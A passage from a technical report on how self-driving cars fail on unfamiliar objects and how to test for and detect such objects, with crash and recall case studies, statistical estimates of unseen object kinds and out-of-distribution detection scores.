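| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The changes of class were more harmful than a single wrong label would have been. The software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a lane to follow that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions, which removed the protection that tracking usually gives a road user in plain view. An object in the class "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's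 path.

A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would still have left the car enough room to stop. At that point, the car was about 48 m from the woman, and the software predicted that she would move along the next lane. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly braking could increase, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. Even with these limits, the car could stop from 20 m/s in about 42 m.

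The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 m left. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because a false alarm could cause an extreme manoeuvre. By the end of that second, the strongest braking the system allowed could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

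The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. The software's perception, prediction and planning all failed.

The object's rarity only partly explains the crash. According to the NTSB, the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. People do this every day, so in the terms of ISO 21448 the weakness was largely a gap in the specification. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to brake as hard as allowed even if a collision is unavoidable. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's system was driving. These changes would help even if the network still mislabeled a person with a bicycle.

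### Correct detections and wrong predictions

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the system detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software still predicted that the rear section would follow the hidden front section forward, so the car braked too late. It hit the bus at about 16 km/h, according to The Robot Report. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

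This was a prediction error. The software had correctly recognised the bus as a vehicle that could bend, and this may even have contributed to the crash. A simpler method that tracked only the visible rear section would probably have detected that it was slowing.

Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, so the rare element was the sequence of movements. A shortage of recordings does not fully explain the crash, because Cruise traced the fault to a software release from 12 January, ten weeks earlier. Cruise updated all 300 affected systems on 25 March.

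On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup in an unusual position, backwards and at an angle, so that it lay across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. The tow truck drove on after the first collision. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes that collision to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which made the software predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. The prediction presumably relied on the fact that vehicles usually travel in the direction they face.

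Neither car had passengers, and the collisions caused minor damage and no injuries. Waymo began installing corrected software nine days later and finished on 12 January. Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* reports about 444 affected vehicles.

The second collision shows a problem with estimating risk from single encounters. Suppose engineers expect 1 in 100 encounters with an oddly towed vehicle to end in a collision. If encounters were independent, the probability of two collisions in a row would be 1 in 10,000. But both cars ran the same software and met the same object in the same position, so once the first had failed, the second was likely to fail too. Human drivers differ more from one another, so a second driver might well have kept back.

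Prediction also fails in ordinary traffic. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall because its software could mispredict the movement of another vehicle that approached slowly at a right angle and stopped (Car Complaint Data, 2025). A wrong prediction alone therefore does not show that the object was unusual.

### Delivery robots and scooters

On 27 December 2024, a Waymo car in Los Angeles hit a pavement delivery robot operated by Serve Robotics. According to Waymo's report to the government, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), the car was turning right on a green light while the robot was crossing against a "do not cross" signal. The robot stopped in the leftmost lane of the street the car was entering. The car began to turn into the rightmost lane, the robot set off again, and they collided at about 6 km/h.

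TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) reports that Waymo's system had identified the robot as an inanimate object and braked hard before the impact. TechCrunch reported no damage, but Waymo told the government that the car and the robot were damaged. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's report does not mention a change to the software.

The system had detected the robot, so if the software made an error, it was most likely in prediction. The label may have mattered, because there is little reason to predict that an inanimate object that has stopped will start moving again, but neither account establishes that the label affected the prediction. The robot had stopped and was facing a red signal, so a human driver might also have gone ahead.

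The delivery robot was probably not new to Waymo's network, although delivery robots are the standard example of a new object type. They had been on American pavements for several years by 2024, and Waymo could have recorded them in Los Angeles. The description "inanimate object" suggests that the network had no specific class for them. In that case, the robot is more like the sofa than like a vehicle that appeared after the development cut-off.

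A more harmful collision, in Tallinn on 26 October 2026, involved a delivery robot rather than a self-driving car. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that the robot crossed on a red light and a city bus hit it, although the driver braked sharply. Standing passengers fell, and the transport company said up to nine people were injured. Starship, which operates the robot, said the robot had misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

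The robot therefore made the perception error, which involved a traffic light, a familiar object. The case still matters for car makers because the bus driver's braking contributed to the injuries. An automated bus that braked as sharply for every unidentified object would put its standing passengers in the same danger.

On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit an empty Zoox robotaxi that had stopped, and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which Zoox wrote and NHTSA published, Zoox explains that a car moving at less than 0.5 m/s could lose track of a person lying right next to it. The scooter had little to do with this failure, since a cyclist or pedestrian who had fallen in the same place would have been in the same danger.

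Zoox paused all its driverless cars and had updated the software by 21 May. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

Waymo has also reported low-speed collisions with other small vehicles and objects, including three described on Platform Aeronaut. One was with a scooter rider in Phoenix in May 2025, at about 10 km/h, and another was with a skateboard in San Francisco in April 2026, at about 24 km/h. In the third, near San Francisco in December 2025, a hand truck fell out of the open back of a lorry, and the Waymo car behind hit it at about 11 km/h. Hand trucks are much older than self-driving cars, but few label sets are likely to include them. The collision may have had nothing to do with labelling, though, since an object that falls from the vehicle ahead leaves very little time to stop.

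### Smoke, flood water and closed lanes

The 2026 recalls concern road conditions more than individual objects. In a robotaxi recall, the company usually changes the software on cars it already owns, and the reports differ on which part of that software was at fault.

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas. The smoke hid the scene, and firefighters had not yet placed cones. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and a remote employee then guided it out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, which makes the incident at least partly a perception failure. Nobody was injured, Zoox found no similar event, and it updated all 105 cars on 15 July.

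Smoke is a hard case for class-agnostic detection. Smoke from a fire is no more solid than exhaust, but it can hide firefighters and hoses, so the car has to identify it or at least detect that its view of the road is blocked. The problem goes beyond one company. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that the head of NHTSA had complained of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to recognise smoke and flares.

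Waymo's recall over flooded roads concerns a planning error. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a speed limit of 64 km/h. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected flood water that might be impassable and continued at a lower speed. Once the software has judged that a road may be impassable, the planner decides whether to drive on, so more training images of floods would not have corrected the error, although better perception could arguably have measured the depth.

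On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving where and when they were likely to encounter flooded high-speed roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

Waymo's first recall over freeway construction zones had mixed causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six perception failures in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo attributes this to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second cause is a planning error, but the report does not break down the seven events by cause.

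The new software recognised construction zones better, changed the cars' priorities and made them slow down when they might be in such a zone. All Waymo's driverless cars had it by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's cars again entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. In another incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police cars forming a rolling roadblock, which is an unusual formation of vehicles from familiar classes.

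California barred Waymo from its freeways in November, and the company then stopped using freeways across the United States. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that none of the closed-lane events caused a collision and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. That description fits a failure to recognise the closure and a poor decision after recognising it equally well. In either case, the June update had not enabled the cars to handle closed lanes in general.

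Waymo issued a second recall on the same day, after a car followed a police officer's traffic directions and then collided with something when the officer was briefly out of its view. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

Problems with familiar objects can also persist after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 8 km/h for a stopped school bus in September 2025, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The car evidently reacted to the bus, so it had probably detected it. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency began to examine Waymo's remedy in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was installed. The cars had driven for almost a year with the remedy and only about three months with the recalled software, so the remedy may still have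 made a difference, but a successful one should have left few incidents to report.

### Where the incidents fall

The table groups the main incidents into four cells by development cut-off and label set. Uber's classes are known from the NTSB's investigation. For the other companies, the last column is inferred from what the software did.

| Incident | What was there | Main fault | Likely cell |
|---|---|---|---|
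| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Person pushing a bicycle | Perception, prediction and planning | Existed before, in the label set |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Articulated bus with its front hidden | Prediction | Existed before, in the label set |
| Waymo, Phoenix, 2023 | Pickup towed backwards at an angle | Prediction | Existed before, in the label set |
| Waymo, Los Angeles, 2024 | Delivery robot | Unclear, possibly prediction | Existed before, outside the label set |
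| Zoox, San Francisco, 2025 | Rider lying beside the car | Perception | Existed before, in the label set |
| Zoox, Las Vegas, 2026 | Heavy smoke | Perception, perhaps also planning | Existed before, outside the label set |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Deep water | Planning | Existed before, label set unclear |
| Waymo, Phoenix and Bay Area, 2026 | Closure signs and cones | Perception in Phoenix, mixed in the Bay Area | Existed before, in the label set |

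No incident falls clearly in either cell for objects that appeared after the cut-off. One reason may be that robotaxi companies update their software often, which moves the cut-off forward. A type of vehicle that becomes common over several years is then new to the network only for its first few months on the road, when there are few for a robotaxi to collide with.

Several failures also developed over time, so a test on single images would miss them. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions, Cruise's relied on a wrong assumption about a part of the bus it could no longer detect, and Zoox's lost track of a person who had fallen beside the car. Waymo's collision after the police officer disappeared from view may be another example. Even if a detector does well on CODA and similar benchmarks, the system that uses it could lose track of an object a second after detecting it.

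### What the crash record leaves out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The report form classifies the other party by broad category. The entry for the delivery robot in Los Angeles is "Other, see Narrative", so anyone looking for similar crashes has to read the descriptions one by one. Scooters and skateboards share a single category, as a December 2025 report on Platform Aeronaut shows, and that category does not distinguish an e-scooter from a child's kick scooter.

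The form does not record whether the object was new or whether the network had a class for it. A crash with a car model launched last month would appear as a crash with an ordinary passenger car. Crashes of this kind could be happening regularly, and no one could count them.

The reports also contain little information about causes. Waymo's account of the Los Angeles collision covers signals, lanes and movements, but it was the press that reported that the software had labelled the robot an inanimate object. Recall reports are more useful because they describe a defect, and some cover events without a collision. But the section headed "Description of the cause" is blank in the 2026 reports on smoke, flooding and construction zones, and the companies decide how to describe the defect. Outside investigations as detailed as the one in Tempe are rare.

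Minor collisions have also become harder to find. According to IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, companies at first had to report any physical contact, but an amendment in force since 16 June 2025 sets thresholds for reporting. A collision at walking speed that damages only a delivery robot might now go unreported, so a fall in reports of minor collisions after that date would be poor evidence of better software.

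Small numbers add further uncertainty. If a complete record contained exactly one crash with a new type of object, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over the same period would run from 0.03 to 5.6, a range of more than 200 to 1. Crash reports also omit the number of encounters. One crash in a thousand encounters with delivery robots would be alarming, while one in ten million might be acceptable. The small number of recorded crashes with new object types is therefore weak evidence that such crashes are rare, and even weaker evidence that networks handle new objects well.

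## What data collection and testing can find before release

Before release, engineers can look for unfamiliar objects by recording ordinary traffic, and they can stage, simulate or generate situations that the recordings lack. They find more rare objects the longer they record, but at a falling rate. Recordings cannot include a type of object that does not exist yet, and staging, simulating or generating one mostly depends on somebody thinking of it first.

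### Estimating what the recordings lack

Suppose one kind of object makes up one in a million of the objects that test cars encounter. The chance that it is missing from n independently encountered objects is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is 37% for a million objects and 5% for three million. A kind a hundred times rarer would have a 97% chance of still being missing after three million. Common kinds usually turn up first, and each new kind after that tends to take longer to find.

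Engineers do not know how many kinds of object they have yet to observe, but they can estimate how often a car will encounter one. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the method to Good and Turing's work on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

 Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give its usual form. If N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n encounters, the probability that the next encounter is with an unseen kind is about

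N₁ / n

The estimate works because the expected value of N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, is almost the same as the expected probability of meeting an unseen kind. A kind with probability p is absent from the recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected probability of meeting an unseen kind is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected value of N₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds.

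If test cars see 400 kinds of object exactly once each in a million encounters, the estimated share of encounters with unrecorded kinds is 0.0004. A fleet with two million encounters a day would then meet unrecorded kinds about 800 times a day. A kind that makes up more than three in a million encounters would probably have turned up already, so each unrecorded kind probably accounts for at most six of the 800, which means they probably involve more than a hundred kinds.

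One sighting is rarely enough to train on. The same method estimates the probability of meeting a kind seen exactly once as 2N₂/n, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. If N₂ is 150, this adds 0.0003, and the fleet has 1,400 encounters a day with kinds recorded at most once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to any minimum number of examples and lets engineers give more weight to kinds with severe consequences.

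A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimator, forecasts how many new kinds further recording would find. If the team collects t times as many encounters again, the expected number is

tN₁ − t²N₂ + t³N₃ − …

If N₃ is 80, another 100,000 encounters (t = 0.1) should reveal about 39 new kinds. For ten million more (t = 10), the first three terms are 4,000, −15,000 and 80,000, and the sum is useless. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that the formula performs well up to t = 1 but can become unstable beyond it. A team can therefore forecast the benefit of doubling its data, but not of collecting ten times as much.

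Small counts make all these estimates unreliable. In an example from Vipulanandan and colleagues, a language model answered the same question 15 times and gave six different answers, three of them only once. The estimated probability of a new answer was 3/15, or 20%, close to the assumed true value of 21%. If one more or one fewer answer had appeared only once, the estimate would have been 27% or 13%. The fleet's estimate is much steadier because, with 400 kinds seen once, chance would typically shift the count by about 20, or 5%.

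### The assumption that a new type breaks

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that encounters are independent, that their distribution stays fixed and that engineers agree on how to count kinds. Independence fails if twenty test cars pass the same sofa in one morning. The sofa is then counted twenty times instead of once, which makes N₁ and the estimate too low. Counting each physical object once would remove much of this error.

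How finely engineers divide objects into kinds can greatly change how much of the data appears rare. Pal and colleagues divided motion-sensor recordings of two people into 1,533 short windows. Sorting the windows by activity gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78, with a growing share of the data in states that had few examples. With an even finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They calculated these shares from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to states that never appeared.

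A driving team has the same choice. Its recordings will contain plenty of examples if it counts all debris as one kind, but if it counts ladders, mattresses and rubbish containers separately, many kinds will appear once or never. Ideally, two objects would count as different kinds when the network needs separate examples of each. But Willers and colleagues point out that engineers can hardly tell in advance which situations are rare for a network, because it processes pixel values rather than meanings.

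A new type of object violates the assumption that the distribution is fixed. In 2015, the probability of meeting a shared e-scooter was almost zero, and the kinds of object seen only once that year contained no information about it. Suppose the fleet's estimate of 0.0004 is correct today, and a new vehicle then spreads until it accounts for one encounter in 1,000. The fleet will meet it 2,000 times a day, in addition to the 800 encounters the estimate predicted. Recording ten times as much before the vehicle appeared would have reduced the 800 but not the 2,000.

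### Heavy tails and the limits of fixing surprises

Even on an unchanging road, finding and fixing failures may bring little improvement if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very rare kinds of object together account for a substantial share of the probability. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

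| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those seen | No known surprises left | 1.01 million |

Each car meets about 1,000 surprises during the test, but the cars differ in how many kinds of surprise they meet exactly once. The expected number is about 0.05 for the first car and 990 for the second. For the second car, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind is therefore 99%. Using this count, a team could check during testing whether its fixes are likely to help.

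*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of the argument, concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a vehicle acceptably safe. The vehicle would also have to detect when it had met something unexpected.

The calculation assumes that every kind is equally rare and that each fix works for only one kind. In real traffic, the first thousand kinds found would tend to be the more common ones, so fixing them would help more than in the example. One fix can also cover many kinds. Training on overturned trucks may help with overturned vans, and a lidar system that stops for any solid obstacle doesn't need a list of kinds. But some fixes fail, as Waymo's repeated problems with school buses suggest.

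Whether road traffic has such a heavy tail is uncertain, and Koopman himself puts a question mark after the phrase on his slide. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a power law, which has a heavy tail, fits driving data from several continents, including rare safety-critical events. The data describe how vehicles move, so they are only indirect evidence of how many kinds of object are on the road. In his more recent essay, Koopman argues that engineers need to catch only enough rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

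### Miles driven without a death

A manufacturer could avoid counting kinds altogether and measure how often its cars kill someone. If the death rate is F per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. Once this probability falls to 5%, a test without deaths gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below F. The distance needed is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, apply this to the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles (F = 0.0000000109) and get 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

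Testing for less severe outcomes takes far less driving because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 4 million miles. In June 2026, Waymo compared more than 220 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and reported 82% fewer crashes involving any injury. By September 2026, Waymo was citing 270 million miles, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. But Waymo changed its software many times over that distance, so the miles combine results from different versions, and it could collect them only by putting driverless cars on public roads.

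The bound also applies only to the traffic in which the cars drove. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that every software update and every change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. Suppose a car passes the 275-million-mile test, and then a new kind of vehicle appears. If 1% of the car's later miles involve that vehicle, and there is one death per million such miles, this adds one death per 100 million miles overall. That is nearly as much as the whole benchmark, and the earlier test contains no evidence about this risk. Traffic can also change during the test because it takes so long. If a hundred cars had started in 2012, they would have been about halfway through when shared e-scooters spread.

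According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 requires a manufacturer to show with sufficient confidence that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. The manufacturer may have to repeat the evaluation if its assumptions about the environment or traffic rules change.

Testing parts of the system separately can reduce the distance that test vehicles must drive. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of three sensors with estimated failure probabilities of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two sensors fail together. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of this is about 1.1 in 100,000, and testing them separately takes only a hundredth of the data needed to test the whole system directly. Independence may not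 hold for a new type of object, because networks that share a label set may all fail on it together.

### Counting scenarios instead of miles

Many manufacturers divide driving into scenarios, such as a car cutting in from the left, and check that their data and tests cover each one. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, estimated how much data such a set of scenarios needs. They used a neural network to group recordings of German motorway traffic into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then added one imaginary category with a known frequency and simulated random draws until every category had appeared.

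The table shows the number of scenarios needed for 95% confidence next to the number that the formula 3/F gives for the imaginary category alone.

| Frequency of the imaginary category | Formula | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

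When the imaginary category is much rarer than the known ones, the result is close to what the formula gives, and the number of categories hardly affects it. When it is more common, the rarest known categories determine the result. The team's 9,841 training scenarios would be enough to find an unknown category with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 if the catalogue had 64 categories, but not if it had 128.

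These numbers are optimistic because they are for only one unknown category. If there were a hundred, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, finding all of them with 95% confidence would take about 760,000 scenarios. Roßberg and colleagues also balanced their data so that staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right were about equally common, so the category frequencies differ from those on a real motorway.

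The larger problem for unfamiliar objects is that each scenario consists only of the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles over three seconds. In this data, an overturned truck would look much like any other stationary vehicle, so a network could fail on it even if the catalogue of scenarios were complete.

Catalogues that include objects depend on people labelling those objects. *AXE* (2026), a report on an entry in a simulated driving challenge, divides recordings into 240 cells by combining six kinds of acceleration and braking, five kinds of steering and eight combinations of surrounding objects. The team found the cells with few examples in one dataset and filled them from another. This is a practical way to find gaps in known combinations, but the software assigns each recording to a cell partly from its object annotations. If annotators had labelled e-scooter riders as pedestrians,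 those recordings would be counted in the pedestrian cells, and the method would not reveal any shortage of e-scooter riders.

Automated labelling has the same weakness. *SCOUT* (2025) trained a small model to estimate scenario coverage from data that a vehicle's software already computes, and tested it on 90,000 real driving scenes. The small model learned from the labels of a larger vision-language model, which had learned from human annotations. Checking a large archive this way takes much less work, but the model still uses the categories that people chose. Waymo's eleven categories for *WOD-E2E* at least include "Others", for scenes that fit none of the other ten.

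Some catalogues are meant to be systematic instead of drawn from recordings. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines 21 driving behaviours with descriptions of the road, weather and traffic to produce families of test scenarios, each with criteria for passing. An engineer can then see that nobody has tested an unprotected turn in fog, for example. The method produces new combinations of listed elements but adds no new elements. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every driving situation and requires tests to cover the essential scenarios in the original design. This requirement does not cover types of object that appear after the design was written.

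*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) addresses a different gap, which is that a set of tests may include every category but in the wrong proportions. Engineers can only estimate the right proportions. The method compares the tests with an estimate of real conditions, which still comes from past data, and includes the estimate's uncertainty in its result.

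### Staged, simulated and generated scenes

Test tracks and simulators let engineers create rare situations without waiting for them to occur on the road. Koopman objects that both test only what somebody has thought of. This limitation matters less for rare objects, because a team can get ideas from accident records, animal sightings and other companies' failures. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) uses crash reports in this way. It sorts them into 20 clusters by type of road, movement and written description, then recreates typical cases in a simulator. The clusters include both rare and common crashes, but only crashes that have already happened.

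Engineers can also use simulation to estimate how often accidents would occur. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) uses importance sampling, which simulates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then corrects for the difference. If a condition has a real frequency of one in a million and the simulator produces it once in a hundred runs, each resulting accident counts as one ten-thousandth of an accident. This lets engineers study rare accidents with far fewer runs. But the correction requires a real frequency for every condition. If engineers assume that a new kind of vehicle has a frequency of zero, simulated accidents with it add nothing to the estimate.

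Image generators can make the scenes more varied. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a system that produces camera views of a scene at a chosen level of risk, by first generating the movements of the surrounding road users. It could produce many dangerous encounters with familiar vehicles. A generator trained only on older recordings has no examples of later vehicles, but engineers could supply a design. Many vehicles exist as prototypes, or are on sale in another country, before they are common on local roads, so a manufacturer could add them to a simulator early. Engineers would still have to guess which of them will become popular and how people will ride them.

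Engineers should keep staged and generated scenes separate from the ordinary test data. Willers and colleagues warn against adding rare scenes to the data used to estimate performance in traffic. Adding a hundred scenes of overturned trucks would make the average error meaningless as a forecast of error in traffic, although the error on those scenes alone would still be useful.

### Holding out known classes

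Engineers can test how a network handles a new kind of object by using an existing class that it was not trained on. They choose a class such as cyclists and remove it from the label set and the training data before training the network. They then measure whether the network detects cyclists, how it classifies them and how the car responds. Real recordings with accurate annotations are plentiful for cyclists but do not exist for vehicles that have not been built.

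Cyclists have to be removed from the training data completely. If engineers delete the annotations but keep the images, the network learns to treat cyclists as background and may do worse on them than on a kind of vehicle that never appeared in the images. If the network starts from a model trained on web images, it has probably learned what cyclists look like and may do better. Under the definition Schmidt and colleagues use, cyclists would no longer be a corner case even if images of them had entered training by accident. With a large pretrained model, a team may have no practical way to confirm that no such images were included.

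The choice of held-out class also affects what the test can reveal. Holding out cyclists, who resemble pedestrians as e-scooter riders do, tests whether the network assigns a new kind of road user to the most similar class it knows. Holding out traffic cones would reveal little about this. Nobody knows what the next new kind of vehicle will look like, so it makes sense to repeat the test with several very different classes.

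Even if a network reliably detects all of ten held-out classes, by the same reasoning as for the 275 million miles, we can be 95% confident only that it would detect at least 74% of types. This also assumes that the ten classes and future vehicles are random samples from the same pool, but engineers choose classes for which they have data, and inventors try to build something different from what exists.

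Splitting the data by date would better match the real problem. A team could train a network on recordings up to the end of 2017 and test it on e-scooters filmed in 2019, when the cars, clothing and street furniture around them had also changed. This requires an archive that goes back far enough and a network that was not pretrained on later data. It would also provide few test cases, because only a handful of new vehicle types become common in a decade.

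## Recognising unfamiliar objects while driving

Engineers can test a network before release only on objects that somebody has recorded or imagined, so the vehicle also needs a way to detect, while driving, objects that may be beyond what the network has learned. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much each input or object differs from the training data. These detectors have improved considerably, but they do not distinguish rare objects from new ones, and most of their alarms are false because unfamiliar objects are so uncommon.

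### From a score to an alarm

The perception network processes the image as usual. The detector then computes a score from the network's outputs or internal features, compares it with a threshold and raises an alarm if the object looks too unfamiliar. Engineers usually set the threshold using known objects alone, so that about 95% of them pass and about 5% trigger false alarms.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the network gives to any class. If f_k(x) is the logit for class k, the score is

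MSP(x) = max_k exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

and a low value raises an alarm. Its weakness is that softmax probabilities can be high for objects the network has never learned. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed replacing it with the energy score:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

A high energy means that no class has a high logit. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals E(x) plus the highest logit, so the softmax score doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, but the energy score does. The table shows the difference for three invented sets of logits. The second set is for the e-scooter rider in the earlier example, and the third is the same set with every logit lowered by 3.

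| Object | Pedestrian, cyclist, background, car | Maximum softmax probability | Negative energy, −E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrian | 9, 2, 0, −1 | 99.9% | 9.0 |
| E-scooter rider | 4, 2.5, 1, −1 | 78.1% | 4.2 |
| Indistinct shape | 1, −0.5, −2, −4 | 78.1% | 1.2 |

The rider and the indistinct shape have the same softmax score but different energy scores. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes gave a confidence of 1.0 to a familiar image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The negative energies of the two images were 11.19 and 7.11, respectively.

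With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax score wrongly accepted 51% of unfamiliar images across six collections, and the energy score wrongly accepted 33%. But the energy score does not remove the problem that Hein and colleagues proved, in which confidence grows as an input moves away from the training data. If the highest logit grows too, the negative energy grows with it, and the input looks more familiar.

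The Mahalanobis distance compares an object with the training examples of its predicted class. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, applied it to networks that label every pixel of an image. For each class c, they took up to a million correctly labelled training pixels and computed the mean μ_c and covariance S_c of the network's output vectors. The distance for a new output vector o is

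D_c(o) = √((o − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (o − μ_c))

The covariance adjusts for how much each value normally varies and which values vary together. If two values are uncorrelated and a pixel is 3 standard deviations from the mean in one and 4 in the other, its distance is √(9 + 16) = 5.

### Rejection by every known class

Scoring pixels individually often causes false alarms along the edges of ordinary objects, where the network's prediction is split between two known classes. *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a network that divides the image into regions and then classifies them. Each of the network's learned "object queries" predicts a region and its class. After training, most queries specialise in one class and behave like separate yes-or-no classifiers.

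RbA stands for "rejected by all". If L_k(x) is the total vote for class k at pixel x, the score is

RbA(x) = −Σ_k tanh(L_k(x))

where the tanh function compresses each vote to a value below 1. The closer the score is to zero, the more completely the known classes have rejected the pixel. Suppose a pixel in the middle of a car has one vote of 1, which gives a score of −0.76. A pixel on the edge between car and road has two votes of 0.5, for a score of −0.92. A pixel on a sofa has three votes of 0.05, for a score of −0.15. A detector that looked only at the highest vote would find the edge less familiar than the car (0.5 against 1), but RbA adds the two votes together and raises an alarm only for the sofa.

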